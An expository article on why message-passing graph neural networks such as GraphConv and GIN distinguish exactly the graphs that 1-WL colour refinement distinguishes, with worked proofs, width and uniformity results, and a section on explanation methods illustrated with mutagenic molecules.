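# The expressive power of GraphConv and other message-passing networks, and the explanations they admit

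## Message passing, colour refinement and explanations of graph networks

A graph neural network is a neural network that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of objects, called nodes, and the connections between them. Chemists use such networks to predict whether a molecule is toxic, with atoms as the nodes and bonds as the connections. In a citation network the nodes are papers, and the task might be to predict each paper's topic. Most graph neural networks are message-passing networks, which store a vector of numbers for each node and repeatedly update it using its current value and the vectors of the node's neighbours.

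One line of research on these networks, mostly theoretical, studies which graphs such a network can tell apart. Another develops methods for explaining predictions, for instance by marking the bonds in a molecule that mattered most. The two are related because a difference between graphs can hardly explain a prediction if it has no effect on anything the network computes.

### Graphs and message passing

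Here, a graph $G = (V, E)$ consists of a finite set $V$ of nodes and a set $E$ of undirected edges, each joining two different nodes. The neighbourhood $N(v)$ of a node $v$ is the set of nodes that share an edge with it, and the degree of $v$ is the size of $N(v)$. Each node also has a feature vector $x_v$, which in a molecule might encode whether the atom is carbon, nitrogen or oxygen. In many synthetic test graphs, the nodes have no attributes, so they all have the same constant vector.

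Two graphs are isomorphic if they are the same graph drawn differently. Formally, there must be a one-to-one matching between their nodes that preserves edges and non-edges and, where nodes have features, pairs only nodes with equal features. A multiset is a collection in which order is irrelevant but repetition counts, so $\{\!\{1,1,2\}\!\}$ equals $\{\!\{1,2,1\}\!\}$ but differs from $\{\!\{1,2\}\!\}$. Multisets suit neighbourhoods because neighbours have no particular order and several may be alike.

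A message-passing network sets $h_v^{(0)} = x_v$ and then applies $L$ layers. Layer $t$ computes, at every node,

$$m_v^{(t)} = \mathrm{AGG}^{(t)}\big(\{\!\{\, h_u^{(t-1)} : u \in N(v) \,\}\!\}\big), \qquad h_v^{(t)} = \mathrm{COMB}^{(t)}\big(h_v^{(t-1)},\, m_v^{(t)}\big).$$

The function AGG combines the neighbours' vectors into one, typically by taking their sum, average or maximum. COMB then merges this vector with the node's own, usually through weight matrices and a non-linear function. All nodes share the same weights, so a network trained on small graphs also runs on large ones. Kostylev, in *Foundations of Graph Neural Networks*, calls this family aggregate-combine networks and notes that the definition is not specifically neural, since AGG and COMB can be any functions of the right type. *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural* (Morris, Ritzert and colleagues, 2018) introduced the GraphConv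 layer, which aggregates by a plain sum. The older layers GCN and ChebNet need a somewhat more general formula because their messages also depend on node degrees.

In node classification, an output function maps each final vector $h_v^{(L)}$ to a label for $v$. In graph classification, the whole graph gets one label, so a readout first combines the multiset of all final node vectors into a single vector, often by summing them. The readout does not receive the edges, so it can only use information about the graph's structure that is already in the node vectors.

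On a path of four nodes, $a - b - c - d$, let every feature be 1, let AGG be the sum and let COMB be addition. After one layer, the end nodes $a$ and $d$ have value 2 and the middle nodes $b$ and $c$ have value 3. After two layers the values are 5 and 8, and a sum readout gives 26. The two end nodes have equal values at every layer, and so do the two middle nodes. No other choice of functions would separate the nodes in either pair, and none should, since reversing the path swaps them.

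### Colour refinement

The one-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman test, 1-WL for short, does the same thing with colours in place of vectors. Its other name is colour refinement. Stephen Unger used the procedure in a 1964 program for testing isomorphism, and the usual name comes from a 1968 paper by Boris Weisfeiler and Andrey Leman on a more general method. Each node starts with a colour that stands for its features. In round $t$ the new colour is

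$$c^{(t)}(v) = \mathrm{HASH}\big(c^{(t-1)}(v),\, \{\!\{\, c^{(t-1)}(u) : u \in N(v) \,\}\!\}\big),$$

where HASH assigns different colours to different pairs. The procedure stops when a round produces no more colours than the round before. On the four-node path it runs as follows.

| Round | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ | Number of colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | white | white | white | white | 1 |
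| 1 | red | blue | blue | red | 2 |
| 2 | green | yellow | yellow | green | 2 |

In round 1, an end node has one white neighbour and a middle node has two, so the colours split by degree, with end nodes red and middle nodes blue. In round 2, each red node has one blue neighbour, and each blue node has one red and one blue neighbour. The nodes get new colours but stay in the same groups, so the procedure stops. On a path of six nodes, round 1 again separates the ends from the rest, and round 2 then separates the nodes next to the ends from the two in the centre. Information travels one edge per round, just as it travels one edge per layer in a network.

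To compare two graphs, one runs the procedure on both at once with the same HASH. If some colour occurs more often in one graph than in the other after any round, the graphs are not isomorphic. A four-node path and a star with three arms have the same number of nodes and edges, but the first round separates them because only the star has a node with three neighbours. If the counts never differ, the test is inconclusive. For example, it cannot distinguish a six-node cycle from two separate triangles, because every node in both graphs has exactly two neighbours and so all nodes share the same colour in every round. Such failures are rare among graphs in general, and *Approximating the Graph Edit Distance with Compact Neighborhood Representations* (2023) notes that many real-world datasets contain no such pair. They do occur in chemistry. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026)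 mentions chemically different molecules that a message-passing network cannot distinguish.

A colouring $c$ refines a colouring $d$ if any two nodes with the same colour under $c$ also have the same colour under $d$; Morris and colleagues write this as $c \sqsubseteq d$. So $c$ may split the groups of $d$, but it never puts nodes from different groups together. Every round of 1-WL refines the round before it, because HASH takes the old colour as an input. Two colourings are equivalent if each refines the other, as with rounds 1 and 2 in the table. They are incomparable if neither refines the other, as with the groupings $\{a,b\},\{c,d\}$ and $\{a,d\},\{b,c\}$ of the path's nodes.

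A network's vectors also define a colouring, in which nodes with equal vectors have the same colour. We can then ask whether the 1-WL colouring refines the network's, and whether the reverse can hold. This is a question about distinguishing power, meaning which pairs of nodes or graphs a network can give different outputs for some choice of weights. Kostylev points out that this notion is permissive, because the weights, and even the number of layers, may differ from one pair to the next. Equal distinguishing power with 1-WL therefore does not guarantee a single network that reproduces the final colouring on every graph. A network with $L$ layers should be compared with $L$ rounds of 1-WL.

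### Computation trees

Unrolling the updates gives a picture of what goes into one node's vector. The computation tree of height 0 at $v$ is a single node with the features of $v$. The tree of height $i$ has $v$ at its root and, as children, the trees of height $i-1$ of all its neighbours. For node $b$ of the path and a network with two layers, the tree is:

```
b
├── a
│   └── b
└── c
    ├── b
    └── d
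```

Node $b$ appears again two levels below itself because it is a neighbour of both $a$ and $c$. In general, *Smoothed analysis for graph isomorphism* (2024) states that the nodes at depth $\ell$ correspond to the walks of length $\ell$ that start at the root, and a walk may revisit nodes. The letters in the drawing are only for the reader. The tree itself contains features and branching, and nothing in it marks the three copies of $b$ as the same node. *Lovász Meets Weisfeiler and Leman* (2018) describes colour refinement as implicitly following all walks from a node without recording which nodes it has visited.

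Two nodes have the same 1-WL colour after $i$ rounds exactly when their computation trees of height $i$ are isomorphic. The proof is by induction on $i$. At $i = 0$, both the colour and the tree record only the node's features. Suppose the claim holds for $i-1$. If $u$ and $v$ have the same colour after $i$ rounds, then their old colours agree, hence their features agree, and their neighbours' old colours form the same multiset. By the induction hypothesis, their child subtrees can be matched in isomorphic pairs, so the two trees are isomorphic. Conversely, if the trees of height $i$ are isomorphic, their child subtrees can be matched in isomorphic pairs, so the neighbours' old colours form the same multiset. Cutting off the bottom level leaves isomorphic trees of height $i-1$, so $u$ and $v$ also have the same old colour, and HASH returns the same new colour for both.

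The vector $h_v^{(L)}$ depends only on the computation tree of height $L$, since one can calculate it from the leaves upwards without looking at the graph again. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) built *GNNExplainer*, an early and still widely used explanation method, on a closely related observation. The part of the graph that feeds into a node's update, which they call its computation graph, determines everything the network uses for the prediction at that node, so an explainer can ignore the rest. Their computation graph is a subgraph of the original in which each node appears once, whereas the computation tree doesn't record which of its vertices come from the same node.

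### Explaining a prediction about a molecule

The standard example in this field is mutagenicity, the tendency of a substance to cause mutations. Ying and colleagues used a dataset of 4,337 molecules, labelled by their mutagenic effect on the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. One well-known warning sign is a nitro group, a nitrogen atom with two oxygens (NO₂), attached to a ring of carbon atoms. Without its hydrogens, the simplest such molecule is a graph of nine nodes and nine edges, with six carbons in a ring, a nitrogen bonded to one of them, and two oxygens bonded to the nitrogen. Suppose a trained network classifies this molecule as mutagenic and a chemist wants to know why.

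An attribution gives each node, edge or feature a score for how much it contributed to the prediction. On a mutagenic molecule with two nitro groups, the explainer in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) gave the highest scores to the bonds between carbon and nitrogen, which hold the groups to the ring. Among the many ways to compute such scores, *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes methods that take the gradient of the output with respect to each input, and methods that perturb the input with a mask and measure how the output changes. A gradient measures sensitivity, so it can be close to zero for an important input if the output has levelled off. A mask with values strictly between 0 and 1 produces partial edges, which may introduce new evidence or noise.

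An explanatory subgraph is a small part of the input that suffices for the prediction. In the notation of Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks*, a classifier $\Phi$ and a graph $G$ call for a subgraph $G^F$ with $\Phi(G^F) = \Phi(G)$. The literature calls this a factual explanation. GNNExplainer looks for the subgraph $G_S$, with node features $X_S$, that has the greatest mutual information with the predicted label $Y$:

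$$\max_{G_S}\; H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S,\, X = X_S),$$

subject to a limit on the size of $G_S$. The first entropy term is constant for a trained network, so the method in effect picks the subgraph that leaves the network least uncertain. Trying every subgraph is hopeless, so it learns a mask over the edges by gradient descent and discards the edges with low values. For the example molecule, the benchmark paper *GNNX-BENCH* (2023) takes the best answer to be the benzene ring together with its nitro group.

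A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input graph $G$ that changes the prediction. It gives a plausible graph $G^{CF}$ close to $G$ with $\Phi(G^{CF}) \neq \Phi(G)$. The smallest candidate here is to cut the bond between the ring and the nitrogen. *GNNX-BENCH* reports a similar case in which one method changed the network's prediction with a single edit, while another needed three and removed the whole nitro group. The chemists consulted for the benchmark preferred the second explanation, although it scores worse on size. Methods that can only delete tend to leave a molecule in fragments. *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (2026) presents two edits that keep it whole: moving the nitro group from the ring to a non-aromatic position, and replacing it with an SO₂ group. Factual and counterfactual methods can also be used in sequence. *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful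 Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) first extracts a factual subgraph, then deletes edges only inside it and makes any further changes by adding edges.

The explanations above each concern one molecule, whereas a model-level rule describes how the network treats a whole class, for example "a molecule with a nitro group on a carbon ring is mutagenic". Some methods generate a graph pattern that the network assigns to the class with high confidence, though Yuan and colleagues warn that such a pattern may not exist in the real world. Other methods produce logical formulas. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023) describes one of these, GLGExplainer, which collects explanatory subgraphs from many inputs, measures how close each is to a set of learned prototypes, and fits a formula over the prototypes for each class.

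### Validity and deletion fidelity

Validity is the share of cases in which a proposed counterfactual changes the prediction, but papers differ in what they count as a case. *CLEAR* (2022) checks every counterfactual that a method proposes against a desired label and averages the results, whereas Villia and colleagues count an input as a success if at least one counterfactual works. If a method proposed ten edited molecules per input and only one succeeded, it would score 10% by the first count and 100% by the second.

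Large edits also make validity easy to achieve. On a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cross the blood-brain barrier, Villia and colleagues found one explainer with perfect validity, but it made an average of 16.8 edge edits on graphs with about 25 edges. Another averaged 2.1 edits but succeeded for only 22% of the molecules. Even a small, valid edit can miss the structure that determines the label. In a synthetic dataset where that structure is a five-node motif, a brute-force search changed every prediction with a single edge edit, but only about 60% of those edits touched the motif.

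Deletion fidelity measures how much the output changes when one removes the edges that an explanation ranks highest. Let $f_c(G)$ be the network's score for the class $c$ that it originally predicted, and let $U_q$ be the top fraction $q$ of the ranked edges. Then

$$F(q) = f_c(G) - f_c(G \setminus U_q).$$

With nine bonds and $q = 0.1$, $U_q$ is a single bond after rounding up. If the score is the probability of "mutagenic" and it falls from 0.9 to 0.3 when that bond is removed, $F$ is 0.6. In *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) summarise $F$ by the area under its curve from $q = 0$ to $q = 0.5$. They stress that a large area shows only that the output is sensitive to this particular intervention, which may create molecules unlike any in the training data. Removing an edge is also ambiguous. One can delete it from the graph and recompute everything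 that depends on the edge set (structural deletion), or keep the graph and set the message on that edge to zero (message suppression), and in some architectures the two give different outputs.

"Fidelity" is best not used without a definition, because papers use the word for different measures. *CF-GNNExplainer* (2021) uses it for the share of predictions that stay the same after the edit, so lower is better. Villia and colleagues use it for the drop in the original class's probability, so higher is better.

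### What an explanation can claim

Morris and colleagues illustrate the weakness of 1-WL with a graph made up of a triangle and a separate four-node cycle. Without informative features, all seven nodes have the same colour at every iteration. Their computation trees are also identical, with each node branching into two children at every level. Whatever its weights, a message-passing network therefore gives the same label to a node $u$ in the triangle and a node $w$ in the four-cycle.

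The network gives $u$ and $w$ the same label, although $u$ lies in a triangle and $w$ has none nearby, because it computes on the tree, where a triangle and a four-cycle are the same. An explainer presents its answer as part of the original graph. For the prediction at $u$ it may well return the triangle, and a reader will naturally conclude that $u$ got its label because it lies in one. This raises the question of which claims about two structures an explanation can support when no choice of weights lets the network respond differently to them.

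Explanations for $u$ and $w$ can still differ, because explainers edit graphs. Deleting the edge of the triangle opposite $u$ leaves both neighbours of $u$ with degree 1. Deleting an edge of the four-cycle that does not touch $w$ leaves $w$ with one neighbour of degree 1 and one of degree 2. Two rounds of 1-WL separate these cases, and a two-layer network can give them different outputs. A counterfactual may therefore succeed at $u$ and fail at $w$, even though the network could not distinguish the two nodes before the edit.

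## Why GraphConv distinguishes exactly what colour refinement distinguishes

Every message-passing network gives the triangle node $u$ and the four-cycle node $w$ the same label, because 1-WL gives them the same colour. Conversely, if 1-WL gives two nodes of a graph different colours, some choice of GraphConv weights gives them different vectors. Morris and colleagues proved both directions. They proved the first for all weights by a short induction. For the converse, they constructed the weights explicitly for one particular graph, and much of the later work is an attempt to loosen that restriction.

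### The GraphConv layer

With node vectors written as rows, a GraphConv layer computes

$$h_v^{(t)} = \sigma\Big(h_v^{(t-1)}\, W_1^{(t)} + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{(t-1)}\, W_2^{(t)} + b^{(t)}\Big).$$

The matrix $W_1$ multiplies the node's own vector, and $W_2$ multiplies the plain sum of its neighbours' vectors. The row $b$ is a bias, which Morris and colleagues leave out of their main formula for readability but use in their proofs. The function $\sigma$ is non-linear and acts on each entry separately. Common choices are the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-x})$ and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts $W_1$, $W_2$ and $b$.

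The formula does not include node degrees, but the sum over neighbours can encode them. If every neighbour has the value 1, the sum is the degree, whereas an average would be 1 regardless of the number of neighbours.

The proofs are simpler with the node vectors stacked as the rows of a matrix $H$. Let $A$ be the adjacency matrix, whose entry $A_{vu}$ is 1 if $v$ and $u$ share an edge and 0 otherwise. Row $v$ of $AH$ is the sum of the vectors of $v$'s neighbours, so the layer becomes $H^{(t)} = \sigma(H^{(t-1)}W_1^{(t)} + AH^{(t-1)}W_2^{(t)} + B^{(t)})$, where every row of $B^{(t)}$ is $b^{(t)}$.

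### The upper bound

**Theorem 1** (Morris and colleagues). Suppose nodes with equal initial colours have equal initial vectors. Then for every number of layers $t$ and every choice of weights, $c^{(t)} \sqsubseteq h^{(t)}$, meaning that nodes with the same 1-WL colour after $t$ rounds have the same vector after $t$ layers.

The proof is by induction on $t$, and the case $t = 0$ holds by assumption. Suppose the claim holds for $t-1$, and let $u$ and $v$ have the same colour after $t$ rounds. HASH gives different colours to different pairs, so $u$ and $v$ had the same colour after $t-1$ rounds, and their neighbours' colours formed the same multiset. By the induction hypothesis, nodes with equal colours after $t-1$ rounds have equal vectors, so $h_u^{(t-1)} = h_v^{(t-1)}$ and the neighbours' vectors also form the same multiset. The layer therefore has the same inputs at $u$ and $v$, so $h_u^{(t)}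 = h_v^{(t)}$.

This argument works for any AGG and COMB, not just those of GraphConv. *Let's Agree to Degree* (Geerts, Mazowiecki and Pérez, 2020) extends it to messages that also depend on the receiving node's vector. The bound also holds for whole graphs. If two graphs have the same colour counts after $L$ rounds, they have the same multiset of final vectors, because nodes with the same colour have the same vector. The readout therefore gives the same output for both graphs.

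The assumption about initial vectors matters. If someone adds a feature to each node, such as a charge or a random number, 1-WL must start from colours that include that feature for the comparison to be fair.

### The lower bound

**Theorem 2** (Morris and colleagues). For every graph with node features and every $t$, there are GraphConv weights for which $c^{(t)} \equiv h^{(t)}$.

Summing over neighbours can lose information about their colours. Suppose the network codes three colours as the numbers 1, 2 and 3. A node with two neighbours of colour 2 and a node with neighbours of colours 1 and 3 both get the sum 4, and no later computation can recover the difference from that sum. Linearly independent codes avoid this problem, because a sum of linearly independent vectors determines how often each vector occurs in it. For example, if the codes are $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, the two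 sums are $(0,2,0)$ and $(1,0,1)$, and each entry is the number of neighbours of one colour.

The construction therefore ensures that, at every layer, nodes have equal vectors exactly when they have equal colours, and the distinct vectors are linearly independent. Morris and colleagues call a matrix whose distinct rows are linearly independent "row-independent modulo equality".

We first consider a graph without node features, where all nodes start with the vector 1. Here refinement can use the neighbours' colours alone, because they already determine the node's own old colour. The proof is by induction. We assume that up to the current round, each grouping of the nodes refines the one before it, which is trivially true at the start because there is only one group. If $v$ and $w$ share a group in the next round, they have equally many neighbours in each current group. Every group from the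 previous round is a union of current groups, so $v$ and $w$ also have equally many neighbours in each of those, and therefore share a current group. The construction can thus set $W_1 = 0$.

One layer now works in three steps.

1. *Count neighbours by colour.* Let $H$ have $r$ distinct rows. Since these are linearly independent, there is a matrix $M$ that turns the $i$-th of them into the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The matrix $D = AHM$ then has as its entry $D_{vi}$ the number of neighbours of $v$ with colour $i$. Two nodes have equal rows in $D$ exactly when 1-WL gives them the same new colour.
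2. *Turn each row of counts into one number.* With $n$ nodes, every count is at most $n-1$, so one can read a row of $D$ as the digits of a number in base $n$. Multiplying $D$ by the column $z = (1, n, n^2, \dots)^T$ does this. Different rows give different numbers, say $\beta_1 > \beta_2 > \dots > \beta_s \ge 0$.
3. *Apply thresholds.* Choose weights $x_1, \dots, x_s$ such that $\beta_i x_j > 1$ if $i < j$ and $\beta_i x_j < 1$ if $i \ge j$. For $j > 1$ this means placing $x_j$ between $1/\beta_{j-1}$ and $1/\beta_j$. With a bias of $-1$ and the sign function as $\sigma$, the $i$-th colour gets a vector that starts with $i$ entries of $-1$ and continues with $+1$.

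These new vectors are linearly independent. Subtracting each from the one before leaves a vector with a single non-zero entry, in position 2, 3 and so on up to $s$. The last vector, all $-1$, is independent of these differences because its first entry is non-zero. The three steps combine into one weight matrix, $W_2 = M z x$ with $x = (x_1, \dots, x_s)$, so a single GraphConv layer can perform them and the induction can continue.

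### A three-node path in numbers

On the path $a - b - c$ with every feature equal to 1, the neighbour sums are 1, 2 and 1. There is only one colour, so $M = 1$ and the sums are already the codes, with $\beta_1 = 2$ for the centre and $\beta_2 = 1$ for the ends. The first weight must be below $1/2$ and the second between $1/2$ and 1, so 0.4 and 0.75 work.

| | Ends $a$ and $c$ | Centre $b$ |
|---|---|---|
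| Neighbour sum | 1 | 2 |
| Sum × 0.4 − 1 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Sum × 0.75 − 1 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| After the sign function | (−1, −1) | (−1, +1) |

The second column of weights alone would separate the ends from the centre, with codes $-1$ and $+1$. But these two numbers are linearly dependent, so in a larger graph different neighbourhoods could have the same sum in the next layer. For example, a node with one neighbour of each kind would get the sum 0, and so would a node with two of each. Including the first entry makes the codes linearly independent, even though it is $-1$ for every node.

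In the second layer, the matrix $M$ with rows $(-0.5, -0.5)$ and $(-0.5, 0.5)$ turns the code for an end into $(1,0)$ and the code for the centre into $(0,1)$. An end has one centre neighbour, so its counts are $(0,1)$. The centre has two end neighbours, so its counts are $(2,0)$. In base 3, with the lowest digit first, these counts are 3 for the ends and 2 for the centre. Thresholds at 0.3 and 0.4 then produce $(-1,+1)$ for the ends and $(-1,-1)$ for the centre. The codes have swapped, but the groups are the same, just as 1-WL recolours the nodes without splitting them further.

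### Conditions on the construction

The weights in Theorem 2 depend on the given graph, because $M$ and the thresholds depend on which colours occur in it and on how many neighbours of each colour its nodes have. To compare two graphs, we apply the theorem to their disjoint union, which contains both graphs with no edges between them. If the two graphs' colour counts differ, the sums of their final vectors differ too, because the codes are linearly independent. GraphConv with a sum readout can thus distinguish any two graphs that 1-WL distinguishes. *Weisfeiler-Leman at the margin* (2024) extends the theorem in the same way to any finite set of graphs, with one set of weights for all of them. A set of $s$ graphs with at most $n$ nodes each may have up to $sn$ colours in total.

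Each colour needs its own independent vector, so the width (the number of entries in a node vector) can grow to $n$. Morris and colleagues give a bound of $2n$ for graphs with features.

Their treatment of graphs with node features is only a sketch, and it has a gap. When nodes have features, a node's own colour is no longer redundant, so the construction attaches the original feature vector to every node's code. Let $a_1, a_2$ be two feature vectors and $b_1, b_2$ two codes. Even if each pair is linearly independent, the combined vectors satisfy $(a_1,b_1) + (a_2,b_2) = (a_1,b_2) + (a_2,b_1)$. A node whose neighbours have the two vectors on the left therefore gets the same sum as a node whose neighbours have the two on the right, although 1-WL distinguishes the two nodes. The theorem is still true, because the construction by Geerts and colleagues covers graphs with features in a different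 way.

The sign function also has a derivative of zero wherever the derivative exists, so gradient descent cannot train through it. Morris and colleagues replace it with two ReLU layers. The first turns every value above the threshold into 0 and every value below it into a positive number. The second multiplies by a large negative number and adds 2, so ReLU outputs 2 for values that were originally above the threshold and 0 for those below. The next layer's weights can then subtract 1 to recover $+1$ and $-1$, provided each node vector has one constant entry. The second layer sets $W_2 = 0$ and collects nothing from the neighbours, so the network needs $2t$ layers to match $t$ rounds of colour refinement.

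### One ReLU layer per round

Geerts and colleagues removed the extra layer and simplified the weights at the same time. Their layer is

$$H^{(t)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((A + pI)\,H^{(t-1)}\,W^{(t)} - q\big), \qquad 0 < p < 1,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $q$ is subtracted from every entry. This is GraphConv with $W_1 = pW_2$, so the node's own vector enters the sum with a fractional weight. After the step that counts neighbours by colour, each node has whole-number counts, plus $p$ in the position of its own colour. If two nodes with different colours had equal results, two whole numbers would have to differ by $p$, which is impossible. The node's own colour therefore stays readable, with or without features, as long as the initial codes are linearly independent.

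The ReLU step also differs. One again turns each row into a positive number, with $\beta_1 > \dots > \beta_s > 0$, but now the weights are $x_j = 1/\beta_j$. The products $\beta_i x_j = \beta_i/\beta_j$ are 1 when $i = j$, larger than 1 when $i < j$ and smaller than 1 when $i > j$. If $q$ is the largest product below 1, subtracting $q$ from every entry and applying ReLU leaves a triangular matrix with $1-q$ on the diagonal, so its rows are linearly independent.

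On the three-node path with $p = 0.5$, each end has the value $0.5 + 1 = 1.5$ and the centre has $0.5 + 2 = 2.5$. Multiplying these values by the weights $1/2.5$ and $1/1.5$ gives $(1, 1.67)$ for the centre and $(0.6, 1)$ for each end. Subtracting $q = 0.6$ from every entry gives the new vectors, $(0.4, 1.07)$ for the centre and $(0, 0.4)$ for each end.

One detail of the published lemma needs correcting. Its proof treats each row as the digits of a number whose base is the largest entry $C$, so the rows $(C, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both become $C$. Any base above $1 + C/\min(p, 1-p)$ avoids such collisions, and the rest of the proof still holds.

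### GIN and injective sums

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, reached the same limit independently and from a different direction. They asked what AGG and COMB must satisfy for a network to match 1-WL, and found that it is enough for both functions and the readout to be injective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. Their Graph Isomorphism Network, GIN, uses the update

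$$h_v^{(t)} = \mathrm{MLP}^{(t)}\Big(\big(1+\epsilon^{(t)}\big)\, h_v^{(t-1)} + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{(t-1)}\Big).$$

An MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is an ordinary neural network with several layers, applied here to each node separately.

A sum can be injective if the terms have suitable codes. Suppose no node has more than nine neighbours, and let red, blue and green have the codes 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Two red neighbours and three blue ones sum to 0.23, and no other multiset of at most nine neighbours has that sum. With a larger base, the same method works for any countable set of features and any fixed limit on the number of neighbours. The factor $1+\epsilon$ distinguishes the node's own vector from its neighbours' vectors. If all codes are rational and $\epsilon$ is irrational, a change in the node's own code shifts the total by an irrational amount, which no change in the neighbours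 can cancel.

GraphConv applies separate matrices to the node and its neighbours, followed by a single non-linear step. GIN treats both alike apart from one scalar, and relies on an MLP to produce codes whose sums are unique. The universal approximation theorem implies that an MLP can do this, but gives no useful bound on the MLP's size. *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks* (2020) calls the GIN result strong because one fixed set of parameters can serve a whole class of graphs. It adds that if there are infinitely many possible features, an MLP may be unable to approximate the code and keep it injective.

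Xu and colleagues also argue that replacing the MLP by a one-layer perceptron makes the network weaker than 1-WL. This is compatible with Theorem 2 because their argument fixes the features first, whereas in Theorem 2 we choose independent codes and suitable weights once the graph is given. With fixed features 1, 2 and 3 and a ReLU layer without bias, the multisets $\{\!\{2,2\}\!\}$ and $\{\!\{1,3\}\!\}$ have equal sums for every weight.

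### How wide the node vectors must be

The construction of Morris and colleagues may need a thousand numbers per node on a graph with a thousand nodes. Networks in use typically have a few hundred per node at most, whatever the size of the graph. For some years it was therefore unclear whether the theorem applied to networks like the ones people train.

A network can code each of $F$ possible colours as a vector of length $F$ with a single 1, where $F$ is polynomial in $n$. *Exponentially Improving the Complexity of Simulating the Weisfeiler-Lehman Test* (Aamand, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses random weights to shorten these vectors to $O(\log n)$ bits. Each node sends one random bit assigned to its colour, and the receiver adds up the bits. If two neighbourhoods differ, their sums differ with probability at least one half. With about $\log F$ independent repetitions, the chance that the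 sums agree every time falls to $1/F$. A table of random bits would need $F$ parameters, so a small subnetwork generates pseudorandom bits from a short seed.

The network that combines the messages then needs only a number of parameters polynomial in $\log n$. Aamand and colleagues calculate that the construction of Morris and colleagues needs a number polynomial in $n$, and that the construction of Xu and colleagues may need exponentially many. The new weights also do not depend on the graph's structure, though the simulation can fail with small probability. The same paper proves that messages need at least on the order of $\log n$ bits, so they cannot be made much shorter.

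The answer is even smaller if we count real numbers instead of bits. *Neural Injective Functions for Multisets, Measures and Graphs* (Amir, Gortler and colleagues, 2023) proves that one number per node is enough if the activation function is analytic and not a polynomial. A function is analytic if it equals its Taylor series near every point. The sigmoid and tanh are analytic, but ReLU is not, because of its kink at zero. For a layer similar to GIN's, almost every choice of weights distinguishes all graphs of bounded size that 1-WL distinguishes in the same number of rounds. The exceptions have measure zero, so weights drawn from a continuous distribution work with probability 1.

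They also show that, by contrast, no fixed ReLU network can have unique sums for all multisets of real vectors. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so it is affine on some region. Inside that region, its outputs at $x-d$ and $x+d$ add up to twice its output at $x$, so the multisets $\{x-d, x+d\}$ and $\{x, x\}$ have the same sum. For a given graph, however, one can choose weights that avoid these collisions.

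*On dimensionality of feature vectors in MPNNs* (Bravo, Kozachinskiy and Rojas, 2024) gives a proof that is much shorter and applies to the GraphConv layer itself. The proof uses the fact that Theorem 2 needs less than full linear independence. Because neighbour counts are whole numbers, it is enough that no combination with *rational* coefficients, not all zero, vanishes. The single real numbers $\sqrt2, \sqrt3, \sqrt5, \dots$ have this property.

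The proof codes the initial features by such roots and then applies, with activation function $a$,

$$f^{(t+1)}(v) = a(\gamma x_v), \qquad x_v = n f^{(t)}(v) + \sum_{u \in N(v)} f^{(t)}(u).$$

If the old values are linearly independent over the rationals, $x_v$ determines the coefficient of each of them. The node's own value is the only one with a coefficient of at least $n$, since the node has at most $n-1$ neighbours. Subtracting $n$ from that coefficient leaves the number of neighbours with each old value, so $x_v$ determines the new 1-WL colour.

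It remains to show that the numbers $a(\gamma x_v)$ are independent again for a suitable $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Let $x_1, \dots, x_m$ be the distinct values of $x_v$. None is zero and no two have the same absolute value, because either would give a forbidden rational combination of the old values. Fix rational coefficients $\lambda_i$, not all zero, and consider

$$g(\gamma) = \lambda_1 a(\gamma x_1) + \dots + \lambda_m a(\gamma x_m).$$

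If $g$ had infinitely many zeros between 0 and 1, it would be zero everywhere, because it is analytic. All its derivatives at 0 would then be zero, and the $k$-th of these is $a^{(k)}(0)\sum_i \lambda_i x_i^k$. Since $a$ is not a polynomial, $a^{(k)}(0)$ is non-zero for infinitely many $k$, so $\sum_i \lambda_i x_i^k$ would be zero for all these $k$. But for large $k$ this sum is non-zero, because the term with the largest $|x_i|$ and a non-zero coefficient outweighs all the others together. Each choice of coefficients therefore rules out only finitely many $\gamma$. There are countably many choices of rational coefficients, so all but countably many $\gamma$ work.

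### One set of weights for graphs of every size

A result is uniform if one network works for graphs of all sizes. *Unifying approach to uniform expressivity of graph neural networks* (2026) classes the equivalence between message passing and 1-WL as non-uniform. In the layer of Bravo and colleagues, the weight on the node's own value includes a factor of $n$, so it has to grow with the graph. For graphs without features, they drop this factor, give every node the initial value 1 and use the same $\gamma$ for the node and its neighbours in every layer. They show that, with exact arithmetic, all but countably many values of $\gamma$ then reproduce 1-WL on every graph.

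On the three-node path with $\gamma = 0.5$ and the sigmoid, the first layer gives 0.731 for the ends and 0.818 for the centre. The second gives 0.684 and 0.758. The ends and centre still have different values, but as the graph grows, a single number per node must encode finer distinctions, so the network needs more precision instead of more width. Bravo and colleagues tested 50 random values of $\gamma$ on two collections of 300 random graphs with 50 to 250 nodes. In each collection, about 45 of the 50 values reproduced the 1-WL grouping on all 300 graphs. On random graphs with 50 to 3,000 nodes, the number of bits needed grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of nodes.

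The theorem excludes countably many values of $\gamma$. These could include every rational number, since the rationals are countable, and computers store only rational numbers. *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture* (2026) proves that, if Schanuel's conjecture is true, networks with $L$ layers and rational weights can match $L$ rounds of 1-WL on graphs of every size, for activations including the sigmoid, tanh and $e^x$. This unproved conjecture in number theory concerns the algebraic relations that can hold between numbers and their exponentials. With $e^x$ as the activation, the first layer's outputs are independent by a known theorem, which states that the exponentials of distinct rational numbers are independent over the rationals. The next layer takes exponentials of these outputs, and that step of the proof depends on the conjecture.

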